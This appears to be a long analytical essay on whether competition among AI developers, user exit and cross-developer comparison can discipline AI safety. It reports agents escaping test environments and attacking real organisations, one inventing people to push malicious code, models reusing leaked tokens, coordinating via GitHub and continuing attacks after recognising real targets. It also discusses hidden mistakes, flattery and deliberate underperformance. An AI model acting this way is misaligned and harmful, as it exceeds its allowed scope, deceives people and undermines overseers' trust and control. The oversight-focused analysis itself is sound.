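Suppose that both contestants are copies of one AI system, facing the same situation, and always choose alike. If one works harder, so does the other, so each still wins half the time, whatever the prize, and both have spent more effort. If the system takes this into account, it does best by doing nothing, which saves each copy 0.5. Two salespeople who agree to be idle get the same result, but either could gain about 0.4 by secretly working. A copy can't gain this way, because the other copy would start working too.

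Contestants who are similar but not identical lose part of their incentive. If a rival matches a share q of any change in a contestant's effort, the reward for trying falls to 1 − q of what it was. To restore it, the organizer must raise the prize gap from 3.5 to about 7 if q is 0.5, and to about 35 if q is 0.9. If q is 1, no prize gap can restore it.

Yardstick regulation has the same weakness. If two water companies are run by copies of the same decision-maker, they will either both stay at a cost of 20 or both cut it to 12. Profit is 0 either way, so a slight preference for avoiding effort is enough to keep them at 20. Paying each company for its own results against a fixed target would still give them a reason to cut costs, but the regulator would have to know what target to set.

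The argument depends on how the systems reason. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, used the word "superrational" for players who expect others like them to reach the same decision and choose accordingly. In standard game theory, each player instead takes the other's choice as given. Two copies that reason in the standard way would work as hard as strangers do, even though they always choose alike. Experiments are needed to find out which description fits an actual AI system.

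Agents may not compete even when each has its own score. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, and some gave up their own task scores to try out techniques for the others, according to an investigation by the evaluation organization METR. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the agents may have been concerned for one another or treated the whole group as themselves. In either case, a contest between members would have had little influence on them.

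Cassel and colleagues tested whether models treat other models from their own family better. They put five models in seven situations, such as sharing a queue for computing time or seeing another agent struggle with a proof, and told them which model the other agent was. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards their own families, while xAI's Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards other Groks. Averaged over the situations, the differences were at most 13 percentage points.

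An overseer could prevent this kind of favouritism by hiding who the other agent is. That would not help with the judges in Goel and colleagues' study, because they favoured models whose answers resembled their own.

### Shared mistakes and shared misconduct

Most of these measurements concern test questions and programming exercises. None shows that models that make the same mistake in geometry would also deceive an overseer in the same way or cover for one another. Cassel and colleagues say nobody has established a link between models' consideration for each other and collusion. Ghanem says researchers have yet to measure whether related models fail together when one writes software, another defends it and a third attacks it.

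The connection could be weaker or stronger than the test results suggest. A model with the same gaps in geometry as another might still report the other model for deleting a log, because noticing a missing log requires no geometry. On the other hand, two models with different gaps might both have learned to hide failed tests if their developers rewarded them for passing.

Ghanem proposes a ratio that could help to show whether a checker is independent of the builder it checks. It divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that somebody else planted. If the checker misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the two are not independent. The same calculation would work for misconduct, but the overseer would first need a sample of the builder's real misconduct, found without relying on the checker.

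Even a very large test may be too small to show whether two systems' rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Suppose two systems each fail once in 100,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case once in 10 billion. If they share a tenth of their failures, this will happen once in a million cases, or 10,000 times as often. A test of a million cases would have a 37% chance of finding no shared failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

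## Whether users can discipline AI providers by leaving

Language models that share many mistakes can still have owners with different aims. The most favourable case for exit in AI relies on such differences. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, a user who can choose among several biased providers does nearly as well as one whose only provider shares their aims exactly.

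### Three assistants with three sponsors

In one example, a doctor consults AI assistants about treatment. Each assistant belongs to a company that wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

In an invented example, each of three drugs is right for a third of patients. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and a wrong one is worth 4. A company values patients' results as the doctor does, but gains an extra 9 whenever she prescribes its drug. If she had only one assistant, it would always recommend its owner's drug, because the owner gets 13 when its drug is wrong for the patient and only 10 when she prescribes the right drug from another company. Since the recommendation would be the same for every patient, she couldn't use it to tell which drug was right. Her patients would average 6, the same as if she guessed.

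When there are three assistants, the companies first fix how each will behave. The doctor then tests all three and uses only the one that serves her patients best. Each company cares about what she prescribes, even when a rival's assistant advised her.

Suppose the doctor's patients have an average result of u. Every prescription is for one of the three drugs, so the companies together get 3u + 9, and at least one of them gets no more than u + 3. If that company switched to honest advice, the doctor would choose its assistant, her patients would average 10, and the company would get 10 + 3 = 13. Some company therefore gains by switching whenever u is below 10, so an outcome is stable only if the doctor gets the full 10. The biases cancel because the three companies' payoffs average out to the patients' average result plus a constant 3.

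The general theorem replaces the simple average with any weighted average whose weights are not negative. If some such mix of the providers' aims, plus a constant, is never further than ε from the user's aims, then in every equilibrium

user's result ≥ result with a perfectly aligned provider − 2ε

A bias that all the providers share does not cancel out. In a version of the example without sponsors, each company gains 8, on top of the patient's benefit, whenever the doctor prescribes the drug she first thought of, because people like assistants that agree with them. Her first thought is right for half her patients. An assistant that always agrees gives her patients an average benefit of 7 and every company 7 + 8 = 15. Honest advice would give patients 10 and every company 10 + 4 = 14, so no company switches to it.

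Every weighted average of these three aims contains the same bias of 8. The closest any average comes to the doctor's aims is an error of 4 either way, so the theorem guarantees her only 10 − 8 = 2, which is worse than having no assistant. The bias would cancel only if another company gained from changing her mind, but developers who train their models to win users' approval all have a reason to lean towards flattery.

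Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of models come closer to a person's views than any single model does. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios as "an everyday person", then again under 100 rewordings of that instruction. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52% less error than the best single rewording. With people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% to 75%. A plain average of the models did worse on films than the best single model, so the gain there depended on the weighting.

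These tests support the condition for errors that scatter around a target, as errors from rewording one instruction are likely to do. They are weaker evidence about companies, whose biases come from what they sell. A test closer to the market used nine existing language models and real answers to American opinion surveys. There, too, the best mix of models usually matched people's answers better than any single model did.

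The researchers also calculated equilibria for markets of up to six providers. Users never did worse than the theorem predicts, and in most cases they did significantly better with two providers than with one. The providers were represented by sets of numbers, though, and no company or language model took part.

### What the theory asks of the user

The doctor knows how each assistant will behave before she relies on it. She can work out how well her patients would do with each one across all the cases she will meet, and she uses the advice as well as possible. The companies cannot change the assistants after she has chosen. Collina and colleagues justify this last assumption on the grounds that a model's parameters stay fixed between releases, but they expect it to fit less well as AI agents begin to remember and adapt.

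A doctor choosing among three drugs also has a well-specified task, with a short list of outcomes that somebody can value. Someone who uses an assistant for letters, medical worries and tax returns, however, would need the providers' biases to cancel in each of these uses.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to providers serving many users who want different things. The guarantee holds for every user if providers can treat each one separately and their goals can be separated user by user. It can fail if a provider has to offer everyone the same anonymous model.

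Suppose Ann and Ben each need a piece of information to make a decision, and do nothing without it. The owner of one assistant gains 1 if Ann decides correctly and 2 if Ben does nothing. The owner of the other gains 1 if Ben decides correctly and 2 if Ann does nothing. If both assistants stay silent, each owner gets 2. If one assistant told everybody, its owner would get only 1, so both assistants stay silent and the users learn nothing.

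If the assistants can treat Ann and Ben differently, the first owner can get 3 by telling only Ann while the other stays silent, and the second can do the same with Ben. Both do so, and each ends up with 1. The owners would have preferred that both stay silent, but Ann and Ben get what they need.

This guarantee covers only information that all the relevant providers have. If only one company knows of a drug's side effect, competition in this model does not force it to tell anyone.

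### How often users leave

People who use AI assistants heavily tend to use several. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users in late 2025. Among the 170 who gave complete answers about this, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and the average was 2.83. Respondents came mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five used an assistant daily, so the general public may behave differently.

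Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible. Their figures show only that these users have an alternative, since someone who uses a second assistant for coding has not left the first. Few respondents had changed their main assistant. The survey found 14 who had moved to Claude and 21 to Gemini, most of them from ChatGPT.

Companies seem to leave even less often. A 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, found that only 11% of business teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026), a review of how large firms buy AI, cites both figures.

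Menlo's surveys also estimated that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% and Google's rose from 7% to 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in Anthropic's rise, and Costa warns against relying on any one survey. But Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, also found Anthropic gaining ground. Its survey of 100 executives found that over 63% of large companies were using or testing Anthropic's models by January 2026.

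The market was growing so fast that shares could shift a lot with little switching. If total spending grows tenfold while a supplier's share falls from 50% to 27%, its sales still rise more than fivefold. Its share can fall because new spending goes elsewhere, even if few existing customers leave. The supplier is still expanding, so the pressure on it comes from investors who expected more growth.

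Firms also added suppliers. Andreessen Horowitz found that 81% of the large companies it surveyed were using or testing at least three model families in January 2026, up from 68% in mid-2025. The legal software company Harvey started with OpenAI alone, found other developers' models were better at some legal tasks, and now divides its work among three developers. A firm like that can punish a supplier by sending it fewer tasks, which a survey question about changing provider may not capture.

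### OpenRouter and the price of closed models

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, so its customers can change model with little effort. Some of these models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, found that open-weight models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Their share rose with new releases and the gains persisted, which suggests that customers moved real work to them.

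Taboga (2026) extends the figures to July 2026 in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*. He counts the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which customers can use only through a service.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillion) | The four companies' closed models (trillion) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
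| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' share fell by nearly two thirds in six months, so customers who can move easily sometimes do so quickly. Yet the companies' traffic almost tripled over the same period. The table also counts tokens rather than spending, and a customer may send millions of routine requests to a cheap model while paying more in total for a few difficult ones.

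Taboga reports an estimate that closed models still handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens from May to September 2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open models. He describes this as around six times the price, but $1.86 is about eight times $0.23. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance.

He interprets the premium as payment for reliability, integration and avoiding migration. Migration should matter less on OpenRouter than almost anywhere else, so quality probably explains much of the premium there. The last 10% of performance may be worth a lot to a customer whose mistakes are expensive.

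Open models may also restrain prices for customers who never use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that prices for access to Chinese models have been "anchored by DeepSeek" since early 2025, even for customers who did not switch. Brazilian ore limited what Minnesota's mines could charge in the same way. But the paper concerns price and quality, which customers can compare before they buy, and a cheap rival does not similarly limit conduct they cannot see.

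### What it costs to leave

The theory assumes the doctor can switch to another assistant without losing anything. Taboga lists what a real customer loses: past conversations, the setup of coding agents, connections to other software with their passwords and permissions, and collections of prompts and tests written for one model. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard, makes it easier to connect different models to the same tools, but services that store a customer's documents and an assistant's memories can make leaving harder even as tokens get cheaper.

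A business that pays its AI supplier 10,000 a month might spend 60,000 on switching to another, including rewriting prompts, reconnecting software and testing the results. If it expects to stay with the new supplier for two years, switching costs 2,500 a month, so it will stay with the old supplier as long as worse service costs it less than that. The old supplier's service can therefore lose value equal to nearly a quarter of the monthly bill without the customer leaving.

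Fast progress can increase this tolerance. If the business expects to reconsider its choice in six months, the same move costs 10,000 a month over that period, and even a free supplier would not make moving worthwhile. But a business that has to retest its prompts for a new version anyway can try a rival's model at little extra cost.

The theory's guarantee for many users requires an assistant to treat each user separately, which it can do if it remembers their aims and circumstances. But that memory stays with one provider, so rivals start at a disadvantage that the theory does not account for.

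Firms can reduce switching costs in advance. JPMorgan built an internal portal for more than 200,000 employees so that it could change the models behind it, and its head of data said the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider". Private users have no department to build such a portal for them. Even large firms face obstacles other than switching costs. Banks, hospitals and governments need a supplier that can document how it handles data and that they can sue, and downloading an open-weight model does not give them one.

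Users who want to leave also need an alternative provider with capacity for them. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models on several tests. Within days demand exceeded the company's capacity, and it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions.

### When the supplier ends the relationship

A provider can also stop supplying a customer. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed doing so on 12 November. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. Its new owner, SpaceX, is Elon Musk's company, and Taboga lists the data Cursor collects from programmers among the assets of xAI, Musk's AI business. By continuing to provide access, OpenAI would therefore have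 been supplying a competitor.

A programmer who prefers OpenAI's models can still get them elsewhere, but only by changing tools. Cursor also made it easy to compare different companies' models on the same work, so when one company's models are withdrawn, users lose an easy way to notice that those models have fallen behind or are better.

Cutting a customer off is the extreme form of something suppliers can do quietly. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, analyses a company that sells access to its model and also competes with its customers, for example by offering a coding tool of its own. It can give rivals slower responses, shorter inputs or fewer features. In his model this pays when

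α × m × s₀ × (1 − s₀ + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from taking business from rivals, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the company's profit margin on its own application, and s₀ and s are the market shares of the company and a typical rival. The right side is the loss of access fees, where p is the fee, ρ is the chance that a rival remains a customer, q is the quality of service the rival receives, and η measures how strongly ρ falls as q falls.

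With α at 0.5, a margin of 10, and shares of 0.4 and 0.1, the left side is 1.4. If the fee is 2, η is 0.5, and ρ and q are both 0.8, the right side is 1.0, so the company degrades its rivals' service. If rivals could switch suppliers more easily, raising η to 1, the right side would be 2.0 and the company would treat them well. Ease of exit disciplines the company here, but for the benefit of application makers rather than the people who use the applications.

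Besanson assumes a single supplier of models and illustrates his theory with rough estimates, so his work does not show that any company behaves this way. He also considers suppliers that keep their most capable model for selected partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. A supplier may do this to prevent misuse, to favour its partners, or both, and other customers cannot try the model to see what they are missing.

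### What users can see

Users can tell whether an assistant is quick, cheap and useful for their work. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, users' most common frustrations were invented facts and content filters. Users who leave over invented facts reward a provider that makes fewer of them, or at least fewer that users catch. Users who leave over filters reward a provider that refuses less, including in cases where the filter protects somebody else. Grok drew its users mainly through its content policy. This pressure is not always harmful, since some filters are merely annoying, but it is similar to the pressure motorists put on testing stations when they looked for a lenient emissions test.

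Rare misconduct is much harder to notice. Suppose an assistant deliberately conceals a mistake in one conversation in 10,000. A user who has ten conversations a day has about a 31% chance of encountering at least one case in a year, and then has to recognize it. If a rival assistant does this ten times less often, the chance is about 3.6%. Most users of either assistant will see nothing, and those who do notice a case cannot tell whether it was isolated or part of a pattern.

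The evaluation period that the theory relies on has the same numerical problem. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a customer needs about 30,000 test conversations without a case, all checked by someone able to spot one. The provider could measure the rate from its millions of conversations, but it is the party that the customer wants to check.

Customers who find it hard to leave a supplier can end up monitoring it less closely. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a supplier that decides how much to do to prevent harm and a business that decides how closely to watch the system after adopting it. In their model, a business that cannot credibly threaten to leave gathers less evidence of harm because that evidence is less useful to it. The regulator then has less evidence to support penalties, and the supplier does less to prevent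 harm while still producing the documents that buyers require.

In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing.

| | How closely the business watches | Reduction in the chance of harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is hard | 0.03 | 23 points | 37% |
| Leaving is easier | 0.10 | 33 points | 27% |
| Leaving is easier and auditors have independent access | 0 | 60 points | 0% |

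The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the model on data. In the model, penalties come from a regulator rather than from lost sales, so a business that watches the supplier more closely disciplines it by providing evidence of harm. In the last row, the business does not need to watch at all, because the independent auditors already give the supplier enough reason to prevent the harm.

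## Comparing AI developers with one another

A user who has ten conversations a day will rarely catch an assistant hiding a mistake, but a public body can run competing developers' assistants through the same thousands of tests. If it could also base financial rewards or penalties on the results, it would have something close to yardstick regulation.

Shleifer's regulator set each water company's price from the other companies' costs. The equivalent for AI would be to charge each developer

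k × (own rate of misconduct − average rate of the other developers)

Suppose three developers' models misbehave 2, 4 and 9 times in every 1,000 test runs, and k is £1 million for each case per 1,000. The worst developer pays £6 million, because the other two average 3. The best receives £4.5 million and the middle one £1.5 million. The regulator doesn't have to know how anyone trains a model, or how low the misbehaviour rate could go.

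Yardstick comparison needs a measurable result, developers similar enough to compare, allowances for their differences, and a regulator with the power to collect the money. The allowances are harder to set than for water companies. A developer that has to pay will say that its model is more capable and can therefore misbehave in ways a weaker one can't. This may well be true, but developers choose how capable to make their models, whereas water companies don't choose to have rocky ground. A regulator that tolerated more misconduct from stronger models would be most lenient with the models that can do the most harm.

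### One test, seven models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already runs the same tests on several developers' models. In July 2026 it was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organizations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

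| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted this way in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the two models were equally prone to it and every run were independent, Mythos 5's rate would exceed GPT-5.6 Sol's by this much or more only about 2% of the time.

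But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so one developer's model helped to worsen the other's record. If the nine Mythos 5 runs resulted from three separate decisions, the count is three against one, a difference that could easily be luck.

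AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to see what the models could do at full strength. It had not told the agents what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted network. Comparing two models removes the effect of such conditions only if the conditions are the same for both. AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

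The five other models took no unsanctioned actions, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model exactly as prone to such actions as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs.

AISI also compares what models can do. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It solved one simulated network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. A security firm would pay more for the higher-scoring model, while a regulator might regard it as the most dangerous one tested. If the regulator penalized developers for a high rank, they would have a reason to submit models that deliberately underperform.

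### Grades for companies

Scorecards grade developers rather than models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, covers nine companies. Seven academics and campaigners graded them from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall scores and those for three of the areas, with an A worth 4.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
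|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The institute hopes that publishing the grades will put reputational pressure on companies, and it attaches no other consequence to them. Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so all nine companies could fail, and a company's grade doesn't rise when a rival gets worse.

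Outsiders cannot reproduce the grades, because each reviewer chooses how to weight the indicators and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The reviewers also work from the same evidence, so they are likely to share some errors. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging seven reviewers' grades reduces error less than averaging two independent reviewers' grades would. Part of the evidence comes from a questionnaire that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four are among the bottom five, and some of their low marks may reflect the missing answers rather than bad practice.

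The institute lists ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". For four companies, the list includes publishing a full safety framework, which states what dangers a developer will test for and what it will do about them. A framework is useful, but writing one takes much less effort than following it.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the index scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. Anthropic ranks first on the index, yet its model accounts for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test. The two results are compatible, because a company can have better procedures than its rivals and still release a model that behaves unsafely. An overseer who saw only one of these results would get a misleading picture.

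Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies only on what they disclose about their models, using 100 indicators. Companies show some sign of responding to it. The eight developers scored in both of its first two editions gained 19 points on average, although OpenAI gained only one.

For the third edition, the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones stricter, and the average score fell from 58 to 40. As with the water companies' stars, the fall combines the effect of a harder test with any real decline, but companies can still be compared within the same year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found several of the largest developers in the middle of the table. It suggested that they had avoided the embarrassment of a low score and had little reason to aim for a high one. Tournament theory predicts this behavior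 when the only reward is for not coming last.

Evaluators of AI developers can also find it hard to stay independent of the industry. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after he and his colleagues had finalized the scores. Another researcher reviewed his contributions.

### Rivals as examiners

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day in August. Anthropic (2025) explained that developers did much of this research in-house and published it late or not at all, which left room for blind spots. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but the company's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with simulated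 misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

A rival makes a good examiner in some ways, because it understands the technology and the company it examines has not trained its models on the rival's tests. It also gains customers by finding faults, whereas New York's emissions stations gained customers by missing them. But two companies that expect to examine each other again have a reason to be lenient, much as two water companies can both keep their costs at 20. The exchange also covered only models already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out (OpenAI 2025).

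In 2026 Anthropic learned from its rivals' accidents without a formal exchange, by building tests that recreate parts of them. One test was based on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also published the full record of its own worst accident for others to study. This approach needs no agreement between rivals, but each company still examines its own models.

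### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank models by test scores or by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers. Customers and investors read them, so a high rank is worth money. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies privately tested many unreleased versions of their models on the best-known voting site and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed the paper's conclusions.

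Private testing can raise a company's score even if the versions it tests are equally good. If luck moves each version's score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will on average score about 20 points above its true level. A rival that enters only one version gains nothing from luck on average. Part of the advantage is legitimate, since versions do differ and a company should release its best one.

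A different weakness of tests with fixed questions is that the answers end up in training data. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether models can fix real software faults. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. An overseer who wanted to pay by rank would have to keep the questions secret, replace them often and accept only one entry from each developer.

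### Four developers and one contractor

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organizations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three incidents occurred in tests built by Irregular, a security company. Claude's prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

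Three other developers turned out to have had the same problem with the same contractor.

| Developer | Incidents in Irregular's tests | How the public learned of them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four | Anthropic's own reports |
| OpenAI | One | OpenAI's own report, after Irregular told it |
| Meta | One | A press report that Meta confirmed |
| Google | Three | A press report that Google confirmed |

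Meta's case became public on 6 August, according to Fortune (2026). Google's incidents dated from May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not thought them worth disclosing because they did no harm to the companies. Until a newspaper wrote about them, a ranking by published incidents would have shown none for Google from these tests. Anthropic raised its own count to four by searching further. In August it found an incident that its first search had missed, and it then scanned about 481 million records for more.

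Irregular plays down the differences between developers. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it traces the cases its customers had made public to a single exercise, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain. Anthropic, however, describes three different exercises in its first report alone. Irregular also says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It argues that they show little about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most leading models could break into it.

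If a regulator had used the charge proposed earlier, with breakouts as the measure, the contractor's mistake would largely have cancelled out. That would be right if the regulator were judging how models behave when they reach a real system by accident, since the open connection was common to all four developers. It would be wrong if the regulator were judging how carefully developers run dangerous tests, because none of the four made sure that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that it or Irregular could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran.

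The overseer would also have had trouble judging how serious each case was. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment. It revised this judgment after replaying the episodes from various points. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had found no sign of misconduct this severe in its checks before release.

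Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases after identifying the systems as real. Anthropic had said something similar about the newest model in its July report, but when Anthropic replayed that incident, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. A model that stops half the time has a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three cases, so Google's record is weak evidence of restraint.

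Comparing the four developers' results from Irregular's tests would not have revealed what they had in common. The clue came from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which began in a different environment and used a different way out. Anthropic has since given the evaluation organization METR access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI plans its own review with METR. Using METR for both reviews makes the findings easier to compare, but both will miss anything METR tends to overlook.

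### A rank or a limit

A ranking shows which developer in a group is best, even if all of them are unsafe. The table gives invented rates of serious misconduct per 1,000 test runs for three developers. In this example, the public could tolerate a rate of 1.

| | A | B | C | Safest developer | Developers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 40 | 60 | A | None |
| After everyone improves tenfold | 2 | 4 | 6 | A | None |
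| After everyone improves a hundredfold | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | A | All three |

A prize for the safest developer goes to A every time. A fixed limit separates the last row from the others but treats the first two alike, so it gives developers no credit for a tenfold improvement. The overseer can correct this by charging developers for each case above the limit instead of passing or failing them.

In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in such behaviour about 30% of the time. The newer models show that 80% was avoidable, just as Severn Trent shows that a water company can earn four stars. But 30% would be an alarming rate for any product that can act on the internet, even if every rival did worse.

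A limit works best when the overseer can say what is tolerable, or can name a precaution and check it directly. For example, an inspector can check whether a test environment is sealed by trying to reach the internet from inside it, without comparing the developer with another. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside testers who run its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

Comparing developers is more useful than setting a fixed limit when nobody knows what is achievable, or when test conditions are so unusual that the raw results mean little. AISI's figures cannot be judged against a limit meant for everyday use, because the public never gets these models with the internet open and the classifiers off. They can still suggest which of two models is more reckless in the same situation. Comparison also takes fewer tests when differences are large. AISI's 78 runs with two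 models were enough to raise a suspicion that they differ, but AISI would need about 3,000 runs without misbehavior to show that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000.

Limits also go out of date. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and it admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

A limit that a company sets for itself is weaker still. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do, which turns a fixed limit into a relative one. If two developers each promise to pause unless the other carries on, they can keep their promises either by both pausing or by both carrying on.

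A regulator could combine the two tools by setting a limit for harms that no developer should cause, then tightening it as the best developer shows what is possible. This would give developers a reason to hide how safe their models could be, a problem known as the ratchet effect. The regulator could avoid this by basing each developer's limit on the others' results, but only while there are other developers to compare.

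## Several frontier developers or one

Several companies now train models at or near the most capable level, so a regulator still has developers to compare. But some people who worry about AI favor consolidated development, in which a single project, perhaps owned by a company, a government or a group of governments, would train the most capable models. Customers might still buy from many firms, but those firms would all be selling that project's models.

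### How close the developers are

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap with Chinese models is also a rough guide to how far open models trail. Amodei had a reason to stress how close the race is, because he was explaining what Anthropic gave up by delaying its next model by six weeks. If a developer leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half its lead.

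Which developer leads depends on the month and the measure. In September 2026, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought other companies would find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google then released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and said that the last, on 18 November, ranked first on an index of coding agents. That is Google's own claim about one index, but it suggests that a lead can disappear within a few months.

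Rising training costs could reduce the number of developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites an assessment by the research organization RAND that the market has some features of a natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several. In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that this will leave only one developer. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do nearly all the work people do.) Suppose training a model costs each developer 100. If total revenue is 250, two developers that split the market earn 125 each and both survive. If it is 150, they earn 75 each and one has to leave.

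### What several developers provide

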